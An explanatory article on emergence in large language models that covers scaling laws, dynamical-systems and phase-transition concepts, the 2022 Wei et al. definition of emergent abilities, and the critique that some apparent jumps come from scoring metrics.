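# Emergent behaviour in large language models: what the term means, why it is disputed, and what dynamical-systems language adds

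## Scale, tests, emergence and dynamical systems in brief

In research on large language models, emergence means behaviour that a large system shows but its parts, or smaller systems of the same kind, do not. Some researchers reserve the word for abilities that appear only above a certain size. Others use it for anything that appears suddenly, that nobody trained the model to do, or that surprised its builders. Another group, mostly from physics and complexity science, wants to use it for cases where a simpler description of the system starts to work. Researchers also disagree about whether language models show emergence at all, and whether calling a behaviour emergent explains anything. Their arguments draw on machine learning, physics and the mathematics of dynamical systems, so a reader needs a few terms from each.

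### Prediction, loss and scale

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, such as "ing". GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It can always pick the most probable token or draw one at random, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is.

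The model turns the text into probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable constants in that arithmetic. Small models have millions of parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions. Training runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

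Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token in advance. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, their penalties are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, and the loss is about 1.8. Most of that comes from the third token. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

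"Scale" means the size of the training effort. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute grows with the product of N and D because the parameters are used to process every token. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses a common approximation, C ≈ 6ND. By this formula, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

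Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a language model's loss on fresh text falls as a power law in parameters, data or compute, as long as only that one quantity limits the model. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Later studies improved the fit by adding a constant, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The constant represents the loss that would remain however good the model, because what people write next is partly unpredictable.

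The best-known version comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues and carries the name of their model, Chinchilla. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes it as

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to finished training runs. The first term is the price of having too few parameters and the second the price of having too little text. The exponents are small. *Predict before you train* (2026), a particle-physics study that borrows the formula, gives the language-model values as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Halving the first term therefore takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the second takes nearly twelve times as much text.

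A fit of this kind is called a scaling law, though "law" is a little too strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model because different regimes can have different slopes, and the particle-physics fit had a much smaller data exponent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that carefully tuned models follow scaling laws even at a few million parameters, but adds that extrapolating from that scale needs care. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it an open question why this kind of loss falls as a power law. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* has since derived a curve of the Chinchilla form from a theory of statistical dependencies in the training data.

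### Benchmarks and metrics

Most people care more about whether a language model can add, translate or find the bug in a program than about its loss. They test these abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score.

The choice of metric can hide gradual improvement. If a model is asked for 347 + 565, the metric "exact match" gives one point for 912 and zero for any other answer, even 913. A metric that counts correct digits gives 913 two thirds of a point. A third option is to measure the probability that the model assigns to 912. That probability could rise from one in a million to one in five as models grow while exact match stays at zero, if the models always write their most probable answer and some wrong answer remains more probable than 912.

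In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" to describe abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A scaling law for loss does not give these figures. Loss is averaged over all the text, and sums are a tiny part of it, so the average can fall smoothly while one skill changes abruptly.

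### Where the word comes from

Physicists and philosophers argued about emergence long before anyone trained a language model, and people in the field most often go back to a short essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that someone who knows those laws could work out the rest of the world from them. He writes that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that studying them is as fundamental as studying particles.

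Anderson's first example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base to the other side, inverting the pyramid, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, so a chemist can treat its left- or right-handedness as permanent. The same quantum mechanics covers all four molecules, but the useful description changes with size. Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

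The essay never uses the word "emergence", but *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, a set of short contributions by eight scientists, credits it with crystallising the idea.

Krakauer and colleagues use fluids as a plainer example. A glass of water holds roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and a full description would list the position and momentum of each one. An engineer who wants to know how water will run through a pipe instead uses bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and the equations that relate them. Replacing a vast number of detailed states with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. It works here because the molecular details don't affect the forecast. Water pours the same way from two glasses even if their molecules are in quite different places. This example involves no sudden change, and Krakauer and colleagues stress that emergence doesn't require one. By contrast, a jump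 in a model's score from 8% to 80% is sudden, but on its own it doesn't provide a simpler description of the model.

### Attractors, basins and bifurcations

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. A trajectory is the sequence of states the rule produces from a given starting state. Researchers apply the idea to a language model's layers, its training steps and the tokens it writes, but a system whose state is a single number is enough to illustrate it.

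The map x → r·x(1−x) began as a model of insect populations. The state x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, r sets how fast the insects breed, and the factor (1−x) represents crowding. With r = 2.5 and a starting value of x = 0.1, the next values are 0.225, 0.436, 0.615, 0.592, 0.604 and 0.598, and the sequence approaches 0.6. Starting at 0.5 gives different values that also approach 0.6.

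Algebra gives the value 0.6 without these steps. A fixed point is a state that the rule sends to itself, so it satisfies x = r·x(1−x). The solutions are x = 0 and x = 1 − 1/r, and the second is 0.6 when r = 2.5. Whether the system returns to a fixed point after a small push depends on the slope of the map there, because each step multiplies a small distance from the fixed point by the slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the fixed point is stable. At x = 1 − 1/r the slope is 2 − r, which is −0.5 when r = 2.5. Each step therefore halves the distance and moves the state to the other side of the fixed point, as happens in the numbers above once they come near 0.6.

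An attractor is a state that a system approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. At r = 2.5, the attractor is 0.6 and its basin is every value strictly between 0 and 1.

As r increases, the slope 2 − r reaches −1 at r = 3. Beyond that value the fixed point still exists, but nearby trajectories move away from it. At r = 3.2 the fixed point is 0.6875, and a small distance from it grows by a fifth at each step. The population ends up alternating from year to year between about 0.513 and 0.799, and this pair of values is now the attractor. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in long-run behaviour at a critical value of a parameter. This kind, in which a cycle of two values replaces a single resting value, is a period doubling. More doublings follow as r grows, the next at about 3.449, before the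 behaviour becomes chaotic.

| r | Where the system ends | From which starts | A small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | all from 0 to 1 | shrinks to 80% each step |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | all between 0 and 1 | shrinks to 50% each step |
| 2.9 | 0.655 | all between 0 and 1 | shrinks to 90% each step |
| 3.2 | alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 | nearly all between 0 and 1 | shrinks to 16% every two steps |

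("Nearly all", because a start at exactly 0.6875 stays there, and a few isolated others, such as 0.3125, land on it.)

Anyone who knows the rule can fill in this table before running the system, and a single run could show any row to be wrong. The last column shows that recovery from a disturbance slows as r approaches 3, so somebody who measured recovery times at r = 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 could see the change coming. An observer who has only watched one run at r = 2.5 may also call 0.6 an attractor, and may be right, but cannot yet predict from that run what other starting values would do or what happens at r = 3.2.

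Each value of r in the table has only one attractor, but basins matter more when a system has several. Farid considers gradient descent, the basic method of training, on the toy loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has valleys at u = −1 and u = 1 and a ridge at 0. Gradient descent moves u downhill by an amount proportional to the local slope and to a step size. With small steps, u ends at 1 if it starts a little to the right of the ridge and at −1 if it starts a little to the left, so the ridge is the border between two basins. Changing the step size has a similar effect to changing r in the insect model. The valley floors stop being stable when the step size reaches 1, a series of doublings follows as it increases, and near 1.6 the state jumps chaotically between the valleys.

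### Phase transitions

A bar of iron stops being a magnet when it is heated past about 770 °C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that an experimenter varies to drive the system from one regime to another. Magnetisation is the order parameter, a measured quantity that is near zero in one regime and clearly above zero in the other. The regimes are called phases. A phase transition requires very many parts acting together, whereas the insect map has a bifurcation even though its state is a single number.

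Strictly speaking, a sharp transition needs infinitely many parts. Anderson wrote that sharp transitions belong to the limit of large systems, and that a nucleus of three, four or ten particles has no rigorously definable shape. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows where the sharpness comes from. In the cases it treats, the probability of finding the system at a given value m of the order parameter is proportional to exp(−Λ·s(m)), where the function s depends on the control parameter and Λ grows with the size of the system. The most likely value of m is the one where s is lowest, and m typically differs from it by about 1/√Λ, so making Λ a hundred times larger cuts the scatter to a tenth.

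The lowest point of s can move continuously or jump. Suppose s(m) = (a/2)m² + (b/4)m⁴ with b positive, and the control parameter lowers a. While a is positive, the minimum is at m = 0. Once a turns negative, it splits into two minima at ±√(−a/b), which move continuously away from zero as a falls. Physicists call this a second-order transition. In a first-order transition, s already has two separate minima before the transition. When one drops below the other, the most likely state jumps to it.

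Even the leap is gradual in a finite system. Suppose the two valleys are equally wide and the second is deeper by an amount d. The chance of finding the system in the second is then 1/(1 + exp(−Λd)), a smooth S-shaped curve. This chance climbs from 10% to 90% as d increases by 0.44 when Λ = 10, and by only 0.0044 when Λ = 1,000. The curve is smooth for every finite Λ and becomes a step only as Λ goes to infinity.

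So a steep curve at one system size cannot establish a phase transition, because many smooth curves are steep. The choice of axis can also make a curve look steeper, since a score that rises in a straight line with the number of parameters bends sharply upwards on a logarithmic axis. Evidence for a phase transition would be a curve that narrows in the way the theory requires as the measurement is repeated on larger and larger systems. The addition scores cannot provide this evidence because they consist of three points, with nothing between two models that differ thirteenfold in size. Model size is also already the control parameter, so anyone who calls the jump a phase transition has to name another quantity to serve as Λ. Lavie and colleagues do so for a small network, where the control parameter is the amount of training data and Λ grows with the length of the input sequences.

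## The view that an ability is emergent if only large models have it

The standard definition comes from a survey of published test results, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, reports more than 5,500 citations of the survey. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still teach the definition to graduate students in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

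### Absent in small models, and therefore unpredictable?

Wei and colleagues conclude from their definition that "emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models." Many readers have treated this unpredictability as part of the definition itself, as *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) does. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the definition without it and lists the difficulty of prediction separately, as one reason why emergence is notable.

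The two claims should be kept separate because the "thus" doesn't hold. An ability can be found only in large models and still be predictable. The insect population in the last section never settles into a two-year cycle at r = 2.5 and does at r = 3.2, yet anyone who knows the rule can calculate that the change comes at r = 3. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest that if a problem takes a certain number of successive steps of computation, a model may need at least a proportional number of layers to solve it. If a task needed forty layers and every shallower model scored zero, only large models would have the ability, but someone who understood the requirement could predict the threshold before anyone built a model that deep.

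The definition guarantees only that a curve fitted to the small models' scores will stay flat, because scores that all sit at chance have no upward trend. Other measures might still allow a forecast, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer or its results on an easier version of the task. Whether any of them works is an empirical question. Wei and colleagues mostly limit their claim accordingly, with words such as "simply" and "directly", but their introduction also makes the much stronger claim that some tasks cannot be predicted ahead of time.

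Wei and colleagues also apply a condition that their definition leaves out. They count an ability as emergent only if the score stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. Taken literally, the definition would cover an ability that improves steadily with size, since the smallest models lack that too. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, quotes their reply in the survey's public review, where they exclude abilities that arise smoothly, get worse with scale or appear in no model.

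To see how common each pattern was, they manually sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. Whether a score is "near random" is a matter of judgement, so two of them had to agree before a task counted as emergent. They put 58 tasks in the smooth group and 25 in a group that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, early large models from OpenAI and Google. Others emerged only with PaLM, a later and larger Google model, and about 40 fitted no category, often because the scores were too noisy. The kind of task was a poor predictor of whether it would be emergent. Several tests of simple arithmetic improved smoothly, while "modified arithmetic" was emergent.

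Havlík objects that this kind of definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the model. He imagines a world in which people had only ever trained large models. Nobody there could call any ability emergent, even though the models would have the same abilities for the same reasons. This is a good objection to anyone who uses the definition as an explanation, but Wei and colleagues don't use it that way. They write that there are few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do.

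"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls this pattern a "phase transition", meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. It cites a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg for this usage. The usage is much looser than the one in physics, because it requires neither an order parameter nor a transition that becomes sharper as the system grows. It also makes unpredictability part of the term's meaning, although it is doubtful that these abilities can't be predicted from smaller models.

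### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden skill

A few months before the survey, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that skills can appear suddenly even while the loss falls smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts.

A model can go from failing at arithmetic to being good at it with almost no change in its overall loss. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss over all the text drops by only 0.0000045, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

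Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's overall loss and its individual skills to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Their argument explains how loss could be predictable even if particular skills appear suddenly. It doesn't establish that skills do appear suddenly, or that someone who measured arithmetic closely would be as surprised as someone who watched only the loss. They say it is unclear when or why sudden gains happen.

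One of their examples also shows that an ability can improve unpredictably even when smaller models already have some of it, so one of the survey's two claims can hold without the other. Google tested a series of models on writing short programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this jump.

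Ganguli and colleagues worried that if a harmful ability appears only in large models, tests on smaller models may give no warning of it. They also point out that a language model accepts any text, so its builders may not learn of an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. They say this problem becomes more pronounced in larger models. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

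### The evidence in 2022

Most of the survey's examples use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question and lets the model continue the text, without further training. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA models' scores follow the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ FLOP.

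Some evidence suggests that GPT-3 calculated its answers to arithmetic problems rather than recalling them from its training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports a search of that text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from its own test, which found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation.

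The second main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less do no better than guessing on average. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP do far better, and the largest version of Gopher, a DeepMind model, reaches 60%.

These jumps are less precise than they look on a graph, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. The table compares the first model that clearly beat chance with the next size down, using the survey's list of models.

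| Test | Model family | Next size down (parameters) | First size above chance | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |

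The graph would look the same if Gopher's MMLU score had climbed gradually over most of that 43-fold gap. The arithmetic results are more closely spaced, so they are better evidence of a rapid rise. Even there, accuracy keeps rising past the threshold, since most of GPT-3's gain on three-digit addition came somewhere between the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. On mathematical word problems, it did better than direct answers only at about 10²³ FLOP and above, which for LaMDA meant 68 billion parameters. Training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and began to help at about the same compute as chain-of-thought prompting.

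The threshold for "large" can be quite low, however. When researchers trained models to write out their working for eight-digit addition, doing so helped models with 40 million parameters or more. The thresholds in the survey range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, so calling an ability "emergent" doesn't specify how large a model must be to have it.

### Word in Context

The best case for the view is a failure that experts tried to explain and that more scale removed. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing earns 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples in its prompt, and OpenAI's researchers tried several other phrasings without success.

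*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* offers GPT-3's design as a "possible explanation" for its poor result on the task. GPT-3 reads from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. Other models of the time were bidirectional, using the text on both sides of a word, and a much smaller one called BERT-Large scored 69.6% after training on the task. The paper proposes a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a promising direction.

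Chinchilla was trained with more compute than GPT-3 but still did no better than chance when given one solved example. PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison within the PaLM family is the most informative, because the versions with 62 and 540 billion parameters were both trained on 780 billion tokens and so differ in size but not in the amount of training data. A researcher who had concluded in 2020 that left-to-right models can't do this task would have been wrong, even though every score available then supported that conclusion.

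The episode suggests that failure at every size so far is weak evidence of a permanent limit. A bidirectional design may still help, since BERT-Large had already passed the test at a fraction of the size. The episode also doesn't show that parameter count is the deciding factor. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model almost as large as PaLM that scored 51.25% with one solved example, barely above guessing. With several examples it reached 58.46%, though GPT-3's comparable score of about 55% on practice questions had not held up on the official test set.

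### A threshold that moves

Wei and colleagues warn that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. They found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, while PaLM (62 billion) scored above chance. That PaLM model also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. It may have had better training data, with more code and more languages, and it splits numbers into single digits, which could help with arithmetic. Nobody tested these differences one at a time because the training runs would have cost too much.

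The model size needed for an ability also tends to fall once people know that the ability is possible. Instruction training first helped models at 68 billion parameters, but another group soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model that outperformed models ten times its size after training on clean, synthetic, textbook-style text.

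A claim that only large models have an ability should specify a date and a training recipe, because it can be true of one family of models in 2022 and no longer true a year later, when other small models have the ability. Wei and colleagues suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. As one alternative to size, they plot MMLU scores against how well each model predicts ordinary text.

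### Gains below the threshold

Wei and colleagues also recognised that a scoring rule without partial credit, such as exact match, might produce some of the jumps. Others later pressed this objection much harder. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with rules that give partial credit and still found the jump in each. They added that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, where no answer is partly right, and concluded that scoring without partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation.

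They also examined the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA models scored near random up to about 10²² FLOP. On all six, the loss on the correct answers improved while the score stayed flat, so the smaller models were making some progress. On the three tasks that require a written answer, the loss curve also bends at about the point where the score starts to rise sharply.

Loss improved before the ability appeared, which weakens the claim that the ability was unpredictable. Wei and colleagues reply that this improvement gave them no way to tell where the jump in accuracy would come. Their multiple-choice results suggest why. Part of the improvement came from larger models giving less extreme probabilities to both right and wrong options, which can lower loss without making a model any better at telling the options apart. The probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a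 larger scale, and accuracy rose as they did.

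## The view that the jumps come from the measure or the prompt

Some researchers accept the scores in the 2022 survey but doubt that the models changed suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule produces the jumps. Lu and colleagues, in a 2024 ACL conference paper, argue that many of the claimed abilities come from the solved examples in the prompt.

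Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent" for a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs on some task as the model grows. This definition is narrower than Wei and colleagues', so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument can be right even if large models do many things that small ones can't.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

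loss per token = (c/N)^α

where c and α are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and another smooth decline would serve as well. Since this loss is −log p, the probability p of the correct token is e^(−loss), and it rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls.

If the correct answer has L tokens and the metric is exact match, the model has to get every token right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. A metric that counts wrong tokens gives about L(1 − p). The table shows the results for an answer of five tokens.

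| Loss per token | p | Wrong tokens out of five, on average | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.22 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but exact match improves by only 3 percentage points. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model again makes 1.5 fewer mistakes, but exact match improves by 30 points. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

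Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. For example, one missed carry can spoil several digits of a sum. When mistakes cluster like this, perfect answers are more common than p^L. They keep the formula because its curves look like the published ones.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check of the formula, which implies that minus the logarithm of the score equals L times the loss per token. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% give values of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. The value falls by a factor of 1.8 when the model roughly doubles in size, and by a factor of 11 when it grows another 13-fold. Both drops fit an exponent α of about 0.9, so a single smooth curve can pass close to all three scores.

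That supports Schaeffer and colleagues, though three scores are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable constants. The exponent is much larger than the 0.34 in the scaling law for overall loss. Under the formula, a rise from 10% to 90% takes about 30 times as many parameters if α is 0.9, and nearly 9,000 times as many if α is 0.34. A longer answer moves the whole rise to larger models but doesn't change these ratios. So nobody could have predicted from the overall scaling law how fast addition would improve. The same formula gives an almost vertical curve in Stanford seminar slides on the paper (ReFORM Reading Group, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2026), but only because the exponent there is set to 10.

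The argument therefore holds only if the loss on the particular task falls smoothly. As Ganguli and colleagues explained, a smooth fall in the loss over all text doesn't guarantee that.

### Small tests and low scores

Schaeffer and colleagues add that a small test can make a low accuracy look like zero. Suppose a model answers one question in a thousand correctly. On a test of 100 questions, its chance of getting none right is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so most testers would report an accuracy of zero. They would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

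Exact match makes this problem worse because p^L is so small for weak models. In the table's first row, the model gets one token in five right but only about one whole answer in 3,000. On a graph, its score would look like zero, the same as that of a model with no ability at the task.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, although their floor is the guessing rate instead of zero. If guessing earns 25%, a test needs roughly 7,500 questions before a true accuracy of 26% is two standard errors above the guessing rate.

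Schaeffer and colleagues also blame the wide gaps in size between the larger models for some of the apparent jumps.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

In the first of three tests, Schaeffer and colleagues used the models OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They generated answers both by always choosing the most probable token and by drawing tokens at random.

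They then scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy jumped at the largest model when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer, fell steadily as model size increased. Longer answers also worsened both scores roughly as the formula requires, geometrically for exact match and close to linearly for edit distance.

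They also generated more test questions. With the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks under exact match. Many of the zeros on earlier graphs were probably low scores that the tests were too small to detect.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute how much this proves. They see irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves and point out that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a "qualitative" match with their formula, without error bounds or a statistical test. They also object to measuring arithmetic by edit distance. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the right answer but off by 7,000.

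The last objection matters less because Schaeffer and colleagues need edit distance only as a sign of gradual change that the exact-match score doesn't show. It can be such a sign even if it is a poor way to grade arithmetic.

Berti and colleagues' complaint about the axes is harder to answer. The graph of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. A user would notice the first rise much more. The better statistics show that the small models were not at zero, but the largest model is still far better than the others.

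The choice of models is a bigger weakness. The experiment included no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap across which exact-match accuracy rises sharply. Four points can be consistent with a smooth curve without showing that performance improves smoothly between the last two. The gap also weakens the case for a sudden jump.

### Which BIG-Bench scores jump

Most of the other models in the survey were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results. They reasoned that the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric if the abilities themselves appeared suddenly, but mostly under a few metrics if the metrics were responsible.

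Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps using a BIG-Bench score that divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one size to the next. A family whose results stay flat and then leap gets a high score. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. The researchers also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, and found that these appeared under only four metrics. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

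The 92% is limited evidence because it depends on how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks used those two, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics did not cause the jumps. Comparing metrics on the same task gives better evidence, and this is often possible because BIG-Bench scores many tasks in several ways.

The jump score can also be low in cases that most people would call sudden. Berti and colleagues imagine four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The typical step is 10 points and the full range is 85, so the jump score is only 8.5, on a scale that Schaeffer and colleagues plot up to 600.

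Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. Anyone who searches that many noisy curves will find some that jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that claims of emergence don't allow for this.

They also used the Brier score to rescore some multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. On a question with two options, the Brier score is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option. If that probability goes from 0.40 to 0.49 to 0.51 as models grow, the Brier score improves each time, from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24. Accuracy on the question stays at 0 for the first two models and becomes 1 for the third. However, Berti and colleagues count only three rescored tasks, and say that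 one of them showed no jump under the original metric either.

This explanation is incomplete for multiple-choice benchmarks, though not for the five-token example. The answer to a single question changes from wrong to right at one model size, but a benchmark contains many questions. If their answers change at different sizes, the average accuracy rises gradually. The average rises suddenly only if many answers change at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

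The Brier score has not proved a general remedy. In a later paper with the same lead author, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that it does not make multiple-choice results predictable, because these also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

### Jumps made on purpose

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure and tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier claims of emergence.

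They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that gave credit for a photograph only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the networks appeared to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs, and the graph resembled a published one for a language task.

They produced a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten digits. These networks improve gradually, but their scores rise sharply if the metric gives a point only when a network gets a whole group of digits right. A network with 80% accuracy per digit gets ten out of ten about 11% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy does so about 90% of the time. They found a similar effect in networks that classify characters from many alphabets.

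In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), an interview about the paper, Miranda calls this an "interventional experiment" because the team changed one thing and saw its effect. The experiment establishes that a metric can create a jump where the networks improve gradually, but results from image networks can't establish whether the metric created the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM.

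Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others are products of the metric. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from their university, goes further. It says that we need not worry about stumbling into artificial general intelligence, and quotes Schaeffer as saying "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

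### Knowing what to measure

To predict an ability, researchers have to pick the right smooth measure before the ability appears. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics after they knew which tasks had jumped. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

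In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height passes one metre. A coach who measures her jumps can predict her success. Barak doubts that we can always predict a language model's success this way, because we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it.

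Arithmetic is unusually easy in this respect because each sum has one right answer and anyone can count the correct digits. A computer program can be written correctly in many ways, so the probability of one particular version is a poor guide to whether the model will write one that works. One wrong character may also make the program useless, while another changes nothing. For a task like this, p^L may not even approximate the chance of success.

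Some jumps may also remain when the measure is smooth. *Quanta Magazine* quotes Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, who says the literature still shows discontinuities with one-step tasks and continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports one such case.

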